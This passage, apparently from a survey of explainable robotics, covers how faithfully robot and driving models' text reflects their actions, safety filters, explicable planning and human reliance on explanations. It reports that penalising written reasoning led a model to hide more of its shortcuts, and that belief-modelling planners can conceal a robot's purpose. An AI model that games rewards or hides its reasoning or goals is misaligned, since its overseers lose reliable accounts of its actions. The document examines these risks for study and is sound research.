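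### Does the text follow the cause?

The opposite test changes something that affects the robot's action and checks whether the text changes with it. Song and colleagues did this with one of their driving models. They kept the camera images the same but mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text still justified the correct turn, but the planned path went the other way. The recorded movement determined the path, although the text gave the view of the road as the reason.

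Manalu and colleagues instead edited the camera images to remove the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason for its path. They did this for between 104 and 164 objects with each of three models. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, so they weren't simply stock reasons. But the path didn't always change to match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right to avoid a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation described a move to the left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same, so the truck can't have been the main reason for the original path. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

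Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 road scenes. Their best model's text suited the hazard in 18.2% of scenes and its path did in 31.8%, but both did in only 7.6%, or five scenes. About four would be expected if the text and path were independent, so there is little sign here that one guided the other. Alpamayo-1.5 got both right in about three scenes. None of the models had trained on such images, so the figures may be lower than they would be on a real road.

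These interventions are needed because the text and the motion can agree even when the meaning of the text has little effect on the motion. ORION's text matched its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, even though shuffled words affected ORION as much as sentences did. In one test, AutoVLA went left or right as its text stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the stated decision barely moved its path. In both models, the text and the path probably agree because the same images and instructions produce both.

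Disagreement between a model's text and its driving can also mislead. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text than the other driving models did, yet its path matched the side named in the text in only 71 of 155 scenes. Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, so a bend in the road could outweigh a small move within the lane. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model's text often still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl, and this counted as a mismatch.

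Asking a model general questions about cause and effect is no substitute for checking what it does, either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car, such as a green light, and which don't, such as a parked van. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly. A model's score did not predict how well it adjusted its path when the scene changed, although a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate link.

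### Training and correcting the text

Developers can try to train models to give more faithful explanations. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether a driving model's description of the scene, justification, decision and path were consistent with one another. They rewarded the driving model for this consistency as well as for accuracy. On German roads that it hadn't seen in training, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded for accuracy alone. The average error in its path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

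As Foutter and colleagues point out, a faithful model is always consistent, but a consistent model may not be faithful. It could choose the path first and then write text to match. Rewarding the appearance of good reasoning might encourage this, and a result from a model that produces only text gives some reason for concern. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Pinocchio's reward is different, and nobody has shown the same effect in a robot. Still, a better score from a judge of text can't replace tests that change the text or the cause.

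Karnik and colleagues correct the text a robot's model writes while it is writing, without changing the model. Their monitor uses the images and the unfinished passage to estimate the probability that the finished passage will be correct. If that probability is too low, the software raises the probability of words that lead to a correct passage. With Alpamayo-1.5, the share of correct passages rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult drives, but only from 16.2% to 15.3% over all 888 drives, which could be chance. With DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about whether the robot arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm succeeded no more often.

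Such a monitor can therefore make a car safer if the car acts on its text. If a robot doesn't act on its text, the monitor makes the explanations describe the scene more accurately, but they still aren't the reasons for the robot's actions. The monitor also added about 81% to the time Alpamayo-1.5 needed for each decision.

*Do What You Say* (2025) addresses what it calls the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap, the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. According to Karnik and colleagues, the method keeps the plan fixed and selects, from several candidate actions, one that follows it. The plan therefore does influence the action, but the method can't help if none of the candidates fits the plan.

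### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the model at what happens between the text and the action. Song and colleagues measured attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input as it computes the next piece of output. While one of their models was planning the car's path, 27% of the attention in the model's last layer went to information about the car's motion and route, 19% to the reasoning text and less than 2% to the images.

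Replacing the decision in a closely related model's text with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its driving score only from 92.6 to 92.4. A network can give weight to words without their meaning affecting the outcome, so the 19% doesn't establish that the text matters. Attention can at best suggest which inputs to test.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than measuring it. An engineer could look for a pattern that appears whenever the robot is about to slow down, strengthen it and see whether the robot brakes. If it does, the pattern affects the motion. To show that the text is faithful, the engineer would also have to establish that the same pattern leads the model to write "slow down", and that it does so for the reason the text gives.

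### What a safety filter can guarantee

A safety filter works whether or not the model's explanation is true, because it checks only the robot's state and the proposed action. Suppose a vision-language-action model controls the beam robot at the start of the earlier braking example, where the barrier filter allowed only accelerations between −1 and about −0.44 metres per second squared. The model outputs an explanation that the path is clear and proposes an acceleration of 1. The filter replaces this with about −0.44, the closest allowed value, and the robot slows down. The safety proof doesn't depend on the model's weights or text, so it holds for any proposed action, including a random one.

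The filter needs its own reliable measurement of distance. In the trials where false text led Alpamayo-1.5 to hit a pedestrian, a filter with a separate laser scanner might well have braked in time, while one that relied on the same network to locate the pedestrian might have failed too. If a model outputs ten actions at once, the filter also has to check each action as the robot reaches it.

The guarantee covers the constraints in the filter, not the choice of task. In one of Trinh and colleagues' trials, wrong object names in the reasoning led the arm to pick up a box of cream cheese when it should have turned on the stove. A filter that keeps the arm away from people would allow either action. Engineers could try to add the task to the specification, but a formal specification needs a labelling function, Manganaris and colleagues' term for a rule that determines which basic statements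 are true in each state. The rule can check "a worker is within one metre" from a measured distance, but for "the robot is carrying the beam the foreman meant" it would probably have to be another learned model, and the proof would depend on that model's answers being correct.

The guarantee doesn't make the explanation true either. In the braking example, the filter makes the model's account less accurate, because the robot slows down when, according to the text, it will speed up. A display that shows only this text would mislead the worker. The display should take the reason for the braking from the filter's log and show the model's text separately, as an account of what the model proposed. The log doesn't show why the robot was heading towards the worker in the first place. If the crew asks the model, how far they should believe its answer depends on how that model has performed in tests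 where researchers changed its text.

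## Can a robot act as people expect without becoming less safe?

A robot that does what people already expect may not have to explain itself. If the beam robot always takes the haul road to the crane and everybody on site knows it, nobody asks why it went that way. Engineers can design planners to produce such behaviour. But people's expectations are sometimes wrong, and a robot that follows a wrong one can hurt somebody.

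### Explicable, legible and predictable

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define three properties that make a robot's plan easier for an observer to understand.

A plan is more explicable the closer it is to a plan the observer expects. Suppose the crew expects either of two routes, and the robot's plan differs from the first in two actions and from the second in seven. Its distance from what the crew expects is two, because only the closer route counts.

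A legible plan, like legible motion, helps an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal to work it out.

A predictable plan leaves few ways to finish, for an observer who knows the goal. The score is one divided by the number of possible completions, so it is 1/4 while four routes remain open and 1 when only one does. (Pagliarani and colleagues use "predictability" for closeness to the expected motion, which is nearer to what is called explicability here.)

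A plan can have one of these properties without the others. When several routes are equally short, all of them are explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take until it commits to one. In another of Sreedharan and colleagues' illustrations, a robot takes a longer route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. Once it has set off, there may be only one sensible way to finish, which makes the plan predictable, but an observer who has forgotten about the arm will still find the route odd.

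### Two models of the same robot

The detour looks odd because the robot plans with a model that includes the arm, while the observer's mental model of the robot leaves it out. The two models can differ in the robot's abilities, its goals, its action costs or the map.

In explicable planning, the plan must work in the robot's model. Among the plans that do, the robot prefers one close to what the observer would expect based on their own model. The robot can't simply plan with the observer's model because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, the expected plan may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient.

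The robot also needs an estimate of what the observer believes. In a home or a factory, engineers can often specify this based on how a job is usually done. Elsewhere the robot has to learn it from people's feedback. Beliefs about simple movements are easier to estimate, since people mostly expect a robot to go straight to its goal.

### Changing the plan or changing the person's mind

The robot can correct the observer's model instead of following it, an approach called model reconciliation. The robot keeps the plan that is best in its own model and tells the observer enough facts to make that plan the best in the observer's model too.

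Suppose the foreman expects the beam robot to take the 40-metre route across the yard, but it takes a 90-metre route to the south. The robot knows three things that the foreman doesn't: there is a new trench across the yard, a skip is blocking the 60-metre northern route, and the site office has moved. If the robot mentions only the trench, the foreman will ask why it didn't go north. If it mentions the trench and the skip, the foreman can see that the southern route is the shortest one left. The office doesn't affect the choice of route, so the robot can leave it out. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of explanation minimally complete.

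They tested such explanations in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Each of 27 participants played a commander with an outdated map of a damaged building and had to judge whether the robot's plans were the best available. Participants could ask for an explanation, given as changes to their map. Some plans were the robot's own best, some were the best according to the participant's map, and some were a compromise.

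| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of map changes in the minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| The expected plan | 16 | none |

Not every map offered all three kinds of plan, so the ratios are rough, but doing what people expected clearly made the robot less efficient. Participants asked for fewer explanations when the robot did what they expected, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which deducted 5 points for a request and 20 for a wrong judgement. Participants, who aren't perfect planners, may also not always have recognised the best route on their own map. The compromise plans, which went only part of the way towards participants' expectations, needed shorter explanations but prompted about as many requests as the robot's best plans. Both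 kinds of plan looked worse to participants than they should have been.

Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. In a companion experiment, 22 people explained plans to a teammate with a faulty map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Those told to be brief mostly gave the minimally complete explanation, which suggests that the definition is close to how people shorten their explanations.

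### Joining a motorway

Following expectations only wasted effort in the search-and-rescue game, but it can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car merging with motorway traffic. The car is designed to save energy, so its best plan is to slow down gently and wait for a large gap. Its passenger assumes it is trying to save time and expects it to merge as soon as it can. A car designed only to match this expectation would force its way into a small gap.

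An engineer could add a rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. The car would then be safe by that rule, but it might still brake and accelerate hard to reach the smallest gap the rule allows, which wastes the energy it was meant to save. So the engineer also needs a limit on lost performance. Within both limits, the car might alternately brake and accelerate gently until a larger gap appears. The passenger can see that it is trying to merge, even though it takes longer than expected.

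People's expectations can also be too cautious, as when a nervous passenger expects the car to wait for an empty road.

### Searching within a safety bound

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, treat the problem as one of search. The robot's true situation and the person's idea of it are two MDPs with the same states and actions. They may have different rewards and different probabilities for what each action leads to. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. The robot looks for the policy with the highest return in the person's model, on the assumption that people expect whatever would work best if they were right. In the robot's own model, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

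$$V_R^{\pi}(s) \geq \delta\, V_R^{*}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the return from state $s$, $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the best possible return from that state, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot may give up at most a tenth of its best return to act as people expect.

One test uses a grid with a cliff along one side. The robot's model correctly predicts that it can walk along the edge without slipping, and its best route has a return of 94. The person thinks it might slip and expects it to stay as far away as possible, which would give a return of 90. Falling would give far less, so the designer can set $\delta$ to 90/94, or about 0.957. With bounds near this value, the robot walks some way from the edge but doesn't take the whole detour.

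The program first removes any action that would break the bound even if the robot took it only once and then behaved perfectly, because no acceptable policy can include it. The exact search then starts from the robot's own best policy and changes one action at a time, always to one that is no better for the robot. It abandons a branch as soon as a policy breaks the bound. Hanni and colleagues prove that this search finds every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats in the person's model. There can be several, because one policy may look better from the gate and another from the crane.

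Their quicker search keeps a single policy and accepts a change if the person would prefer it and the bound still holds. They state a theorem that the search always ends with one of the unbeaten policies, but the argument seems to have a gap. Suppose the foreman would like one change, but it satisfies the bound only when combined with a second change that looks worse to the foreman on its own. The search rejects both and stops, even if the two together would satisfy the bound and come closer to what the foreman expects. The policy it returns still satisfies the bound, so the gap can make the robot less explicable but not less safe.

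The size of the search is a more serious limit. A grid of 4 by 5 squares, with 16 squares where the robot chooses among four actions, has $4^{16}$ possible policies, or about 4.3 billion. With $\delta = 0.85$, the exact search examined about 274,000 of them and took 164 minutes on a laptop, while the quick search examined 19 in under a second. A grid of 4 by 100 squares required sorting the states into ten groups and making the robot act the same way throughout each group. The proofs then hold only if the states in each group require the same action. Both methods also need the two models in full, including the one in the person's head.

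The bound is reliable only if the rewards give every unsafe policy a low return, but a return is an average. Suppose that the beam robot's best policy has a return of 100 and that hitting a worker subtracts 1,000 from the return. A policy that hits a worker on one trip in 200 loses 5 on average. Its return of 95 is above a bound of 90, so it counts as safe under this definition.

A real robot also used the quick search to fetch a napkin for a person at a dining table. The person expected the robot to put the napkin beside the plate, because that spot was within an arm's length of the robot. A vase of water stood in the way, and the robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, where the person could not easily reach it. With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot drove its base around to the other side and put the napkin by the plate. With $\delta = 0.80$, it could move the vase first.

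### Learning what people expect

The later paper, *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, replaces the search with reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its policy by trial and error. The new method can handle continuous positions and speeds, and it no longer requires the person's model to be written out.

It starts from an explicability score that compares two sets of probabilities. One, $p_R$, says how likely the robot is to follow each possible path. The other, $p_H$, says how likely the person thinks each path is. The score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

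$$-D_{KL}(p_R \,\|\, p_H) = -\sum_{\tau} p_R(\tau) \ln \frac{p_R(\tau)}{p_H(\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the paths $\tau$. Suppose the beam robot takes the haul road on 90% of trips and the yard on 10%. If the crew expects those same percentages, the score is 0, the highest possible. If the crew expects each route half the time, the score is −0.37. If the crew expects the yard on 90% of trips, the score is −1.76.

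Hanni and colleagues don't maximise this score directly. An earlier method showed people pairs of paths, asked which one they would expect, and trained a reward function $u$ on the answers. They use such a function and drop the parts of the score that reward the robot for varying its behaviour. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_u(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \geq d_0 \ \text{ and } \ J_C(\pi) \leq d_1$$

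where $J_u$, $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected totals of $u$, of the robot's own task reward and of a safety cost. The simplification changes what the robot aims for. If the crew thinks the haul road 60% likely and the yard 40%, the original score is best when the robot splits its trips in the same proportions. The simplified one is best when it always takes the haul road. On a building site that is probably an improvement.

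It is easier for an engineer to set two limits, the worst acceptable performance and the highest acceptable cost, than to choose weights for a single sum. With weights, a robot can make up for doing its job badly by behaving very much as people expect. The learning algorithm changes the policy in small steps that should respect both limits. If a step breaks a limit by mistake, the algorithm uses the next steps to get back within it and ignores people's expectations until then.

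In the first simulated test, a robot had to reach a goal while considering the expectations of a person who didn't know that some areas were hazardous and thought that some boxes were fragile. A robot that pursued only its task pushed a box aside. A robot that pursued only the person's expectations avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. A robot that added the two aims together did the same. A robot using the new method avoided both the boxes and the hazards. None of the other three robots had a safety limit, so the test shows that the limit matters, but it doesn't show that the new method is better than other safe methods.

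In the second test, the person expected the robot to press two buttons before going to the goal. The limit on lost performance allowed only one detour, so the robot pressed the nearer button and skipped the other.

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to pass a person a cup. The person wanted it close by, but a glass (actually an empty plastic bottle) stood in the way, and the expected movement knocked it over. A version of the method with no limit on lost performance picked up the glass and moved it elsewhere before delivering the cup. The full method nudged the glass aside and carried on, which was quicker.

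In all three tests, the researchers supplied the expectations themselves. Nobody has yet shown that people watching these robots find them less surprising.

### What a limit on average cost promises

The safety limit applies to the expected total cost, which is a much weaker guarantee than no collisions at all. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the beam robot may have about one collision in every hundred trips. At 40 trips a day, that is two per five-day week. The true rate could be somewhat higher because later costs count for less. In the test with the buttons, the limit on the cost of collisions was 2.5, so collisions could have happened even if the robot had fully complied.

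The kind of shield described earlier limits the risk of each action, whereas a limit on average risk over whole trips lets a robot be reckless on a few trips if it is very careful on most. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may break stricter safety rules during learning and afterwards, and they suggest adding a shield.

That would restore the guarantee, but the shield might make the robot's behaviour less explicable. Suppose the beam robot has learned to pass the bricklayers at the speed they expect. If the shield then makes it brake hard, the robot stays safe but does something they don't expect. How the shield intervenes therefore affects whether the robot still behaves as people expect.

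### A filter that stays close to the driver

In the largest experiment on this question, 83 people drove a simulated racing car round the Silverstone circuit. Oh and colleagues compared the last-resort filter with a smooth filter, built on the barrier condition, that let drivers use up at most 30% of the remaining safety margin in each step.

Everyone drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and then alone for another five. Twenty-nine people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. All of them had been told that they might receive help from an AI, so that believing in an assistant would affect the groups equally. In both filter groups, arrows on the screen showed how much the filter was changing the steering and the pedals.

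| Measure | Smooth filter against no assistance | Smooth filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Jerkiness of the car's motion | No significant difference | Less jerky |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

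The smooth filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But the smooth filter changed the drivers' inputs less, by 0.184 on average compared with 0.305, on a scale where the steering and each pedal run from −1 to 1. People evidently minded small corrections less than larger ones, even though the small ones were more frequent.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter doesn't reduce agency or comfort compared with driving unaided, but their only evidence is that the differences weren't significant. With fewer than 30 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest loss of control, and the unaided drivers did report the most control on average. The simulator didn't move, so the comfort results reflect how smooth the drive looked and the car's calculated motion, not how the ride would feel in a real car.

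The study's evidence is weakest on the question that matters most here, whether the filter did what drivers expected. Drivers rated two statements, one that the assistant's actions were predictable and one that those actions sometimes surprised them. Agreement with one should have meant disagreement with the other, but the usual measure of consistency was only 0.175, where 0.7 is a common minimum. A driver could reasonably accept both statements, since an assistant can be predictable in general and still cause an occasional surprise. The last-resort filter scored as less predictable than no assistance, but the scale is too unreliable for this to mean much.

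Both filters rely on a learned approximation of the safety value function, which Oh and colleagues trained for more than three weeks in the simulator. The approximation appears to be inexact, because too many cars failed when the filter could choose any action that the network rated as safe. They therefore restricted the filter to mixtures of the driver's action and a separately learned emergency manoeuvre. After that, failures were close to zero. This is good evidence about this car on this track in ideal weather, but it isn't a formal guarantee. They also didn't prepare the filter for an opponent who tries to cause a crash, because it would then have had to prevent all overtaking.

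### When expected behaviour is enough

Behaving as expected has an advantage over explaining because it helps people who have no time to read an explanation or don't know they could ask for one. A visitor at the fence who sees the beam robot keep to the left of the haul road can step to the right without learning anything about its controller.

Acting as people expect can replace an explanation when the expectation is harmless and easy to meet. The robot may as well follow convention when choosing which side of the road to use or which of two equal deliveries to make first, since these choices are mostly a matter of convention.

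If acting as people expect would make the robot much less efficient, an explanation is usually the better choice, because the robot has to mention the trench only once but would otherwise take a detour on every trip. Without an explanation, the cliff robot could go on avoiding the edge for years because somebody wrongly thinks that it slips. For repeated tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend a third option, changing the surroundings so that the expected plan becomes the efficient one, as the contractor could do by bridging the trench.

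The difficult cases arise when the expectation rests on a mistake about what the robot can do. The person at the dining table believed that the arm could reach any spot within its length. The robot drove round the table and put the napkin by the plate, so nothing corrected that belief. Tomorrow the same person may put a cup of hot tea behind the vase and ask for it. By meeting the expectation, the robot has prolonged the misunderstanding, and the next failure will be more surprising.

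A smooth filter can also hide danger from its own user. A driver who brakes too late and gets a gentle correction may never find out how close the car was to leaving the track. In the third session of the racing study, drivers whose filter had been removed were slower than they had been with it, while those who had never had one kept improving. None of these differences in lap time was significant, so this is only weak evidence. The arrows on the screen were meant to help with this problem, but both filters had them, so the experiment can't show whether they did.

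A planner that models people's beliefs can also use that model to hide the robot's purpose, and Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to such methods. For example, the beam robot that photographs late workers could take the pictures while following a route that everybody considers normal.

A reasonable test of whether a robot should explain its behaviour is whether the person would act differently if they knew the real reason for it. Suppose the beam robot keeps well away from the bricklayers. It needn't explain this if it does so only because they prefer the distance. But if it keeps away because its brakes are weak in the mud, they should know, since one of them may be about to step out in front of it.

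## Do explanations lead people to trust robots the right amount?

Suppose the beam robot tells the bricklayers that its brakes are weak in mud. The explanation works if they keep further away on wet days and carry on as before on dry ones. Few experiments on robots that explain themselves measure this kind of change in behaviour. Most ask people how much they trust the robot or how satisfied they are with its explanations, but a worker who relies on the robot blindly can give the same high rating as one who relies on it with good judgement.

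### Following and refusing

A useful test has to include cases where the robot is right and cases where it is wrong, and record what people do in each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice; appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Suppose the beam robot shows a green light when it judges that workers can safely cross behind it. In 100 cases, the light is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. One crew sees only the light. Another also hears a reason, "no vehicles detected", which sounds just as convincing when the robot has missed a dumper truck. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

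| | Light only | Light and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Crosses when it is safe (out of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Refuses when it is dangerous (out of 20) | 16 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 74 |

The explanation raises trust, and the crew makes better use of the light when it is right. But the crew also walks into danger 14 times instead of 4 and makes fewer correct decisions overall. With the light alone, the crew crosses in 75% of the safe cases and 20% of the dangerous ones. With the explanation, it crosses in 85% of the safe cases and 70% of the dangerous ones, so it barely distinguishes between them.

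The total number of correct decisions can also be misleading. If the explanation had led workers to cross in 72 of the safe cases, the total would have been 78, better than 76, even with the same 14 dangerous crossings. A test should report the two rates separately, because a dangerous crossing could kill someone, while refusing a safe one only wastes a minute.

Trust is not the same as reliance, but it does influence what people do. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to answer 30 questions with an on-screen assistant's help and to rate their trust in it after each one. The higher the rating, the more often people switched to the assistant's answer on the next question, whether or not it was right. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their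 trust was low and 40% otherwise. An explanation that simply raises trust would probably lead people to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another experiment on advice from an AI system, found a mild version of this pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, but the paper warns against concluding that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

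### Robots that people like better

In an early robot experiment, explanations did little to improve even participants' ratings. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues showed 92 people online videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses (*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2022). In two of the three groups, one robot gave a reason for each move, such as having blocked its opponent, while the other only announced its moves. In the control group, neither robot gave reasons. After each of three short clips, participants bet on which robot would win.

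People rated the explaining robot as more lively and human-like, but not as more competent, intelligent or safe. In the groups where one robot gave explanations, participants placed 90 of their 183 bets (49%) on it. Both robots used the same learned controller, so favouring the one that explained would have been a mistake. Separate software produced the explanations afterwards from 12 hand-written rules, so they had nothing to do with how the robots chose their moves. But irrelevant cues did sway participants in the control group, who placed 57 bets on the red robot and 36 on the blue one, although the two played equally well.

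*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 12 people who relied on a four-legged robot to guide them along a hallway by a harness. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Every two or three seconds, a language model turned data from the robot into a spoken comment of about eight words. Each person tried one version that mentioned only obstacles, one that added the planned route, and one that gave both more often.

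Across participants, trust in the robot and satisfaction with its explanations had a correlation of 0.949, where 1 would be perfect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people filled in both questionnaires straight after the same walk, and the trust questionnaire included questions about the robot's communication. Someone who enjoyed the walk would probably give high scores on both. The version with the route and less frequent comments got the best ratings, scoring 3.74 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.26 for the version with more frequent comments. The difference in trust between these two versions, 3.81 against 3.49, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

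The robot in Young and colleagues' study sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Its object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Yet both blind or visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot more because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Confident wording can evidently raise trust in a system that makes mistakes. Young and colleagues did not measure reliance, but they could have recorded whether people began to turn when the robot announced a nonexistent turn.

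Explanations can also improve ratings after a failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people solve six puzzles with a physical robot that was programmed to fail on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. It then either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and, where possible, fixed it.

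People gave higher ratings for trust and intelligence when the robot acknowledged its failures. Higher ratings were reasonable when the robot also corrected the mistake, because that made it more useful. But the vague apology also raised ratings, even though it fixed nothing and the robot was just as likely to fail again. Repeating the same failure lowered ratings less than three different failures did. That may also be reasonable, since people can plan around a fault they have seen before.

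### Following a robot that may be wrong

People can over-rely on a robot that explains nothing. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2016), a robot guided each participant in an ordinary task before artificial smoke filled the building and the fire alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier.

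In further small studies, the researchers could deter people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants may have guessed that they were in no real danger, or followed out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. If the result holds in real emergencies, a warning about a robot's limits may need to come when people are deciding whether to follow it, since a bad experience minutes earlier did not stop them.

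People have a clearer reason to hesitate when a robot contradicts their memory. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a household health robot tells a user at 4 pm that it is time for their medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. In the low-transparency version, the robot repeats the time. In the high-transparency version, it gives details from its records, which mention an iPad and the family's shared account. Participants imagined that they were the user and chose what to do.

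| Version | Followed the robot | Followed the user's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 61 | 22 |
| High transparency | 52 | 31 |

Another ten people chose neither time. Most people sided with the robot in both versions, 73% without its explanation and 63% with it. This difference was not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect of ten points. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

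The explanation changed what people thought had happened. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user was mistaken, compared with 22% of those who saw the more transparent one. The share who suspected somebody else had altered the schedule rose from 5% to 35%. Of the 35 people who suspected this, 12 still took the medicine when the robot said to. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this change in reasoning.

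The study shows that people tend to defer to the robot. Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as overtrust, but showing that people defer too much would require a correct answer, and the video never reveals who was right. If a doctor had moved the dose to 4 pm, the 113 people who followed the robot would have chosen correctly.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), by Silva, Schrum and colleagues, comes closer to the needed test. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why, but about 30% of the time it recommended the opposite of the best direction. The researchers counted how often participants accepted these bad recommendations.

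The researchers had also planted clues in the explanations. One that mentioned the weather, for example, always accompanied a wrong suggestion, and participants learned beforehand to look for such signs. In the first study, with 30 people, explanations in sentences led to fewer mistakes than decision trees or highlighted images. People did not always do best with the kind of explanation they preferred. In a second study, software that chose explanations based on both a person's preferences and their performance led to fewer mistakes than software that used preferences alone or chose at random.

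These results show that people can use an explanation to catch a robot's errors if the explanation contains a reliable sign of them. Real robots seldom provide such a sign. For the beam robot, the nearest equivalent would be a measured value, such as low visibility or a distance that changes sharply between readings. The first study also had no group without explanations, so it compares kinds of explanation but cannot show the effect of giving one at all.

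### When people hear that a system is verified

A contractor could put up a sign saying only that the beam robot is formally verified. The closest experiment on this idea is about finance. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it.

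One group read about an AI adviser with no quality assurance. A second group read that the German inspection body TÜV had certified the AI's processes. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI worked correctly. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

| | AI, no assurance | AI, certified | AI, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| How well people felt they understood the adviser (out of 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
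| Average sum invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median sum invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

Neither certification nor verification significantly affected trust or the amount invested. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median investment with the verified adviser as a hint of an effect on behaviour, but the amounts varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance. The only significant difference among the AI advisers was that people felt they understood the verified one better than the one with no assurance. The researchers did not test people's actual understanding, and the description of the proof included little about how the adviser chose investments, so people may have been mistaken.

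Afterwards, participants heard that their money had either grown by 10% a year for five years or shrunk by 3% a year. This result had a large effect on trust, evidently much larger than the effect of a proof, although the text also mentioned market conditions as a cause.

They may have been partly reasonable to be indifferent to the proof. The researchers' example of a provable property is that cautious clients always get low-risk portfolios, which does not guarantee a profit. The money was also imaginary, and few people know what formal verification is. A "verified" sign on the beam robot would have the same problem, since a proof that the robot keeps one metre from anything ahead does not show that it is safe to stand beside its swinging beam. People struggle to work out what a specification allows even when they can read it, and the word "verified" tells them much less. A sign that stated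 the proved rule and its conditions might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that it is a mistake to assume explanations lead people to trust a system appropriately. Drawing on an earlier experiment, it argues that people treat an explanation as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging its content. In that experiment, when the model was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites a study in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones.

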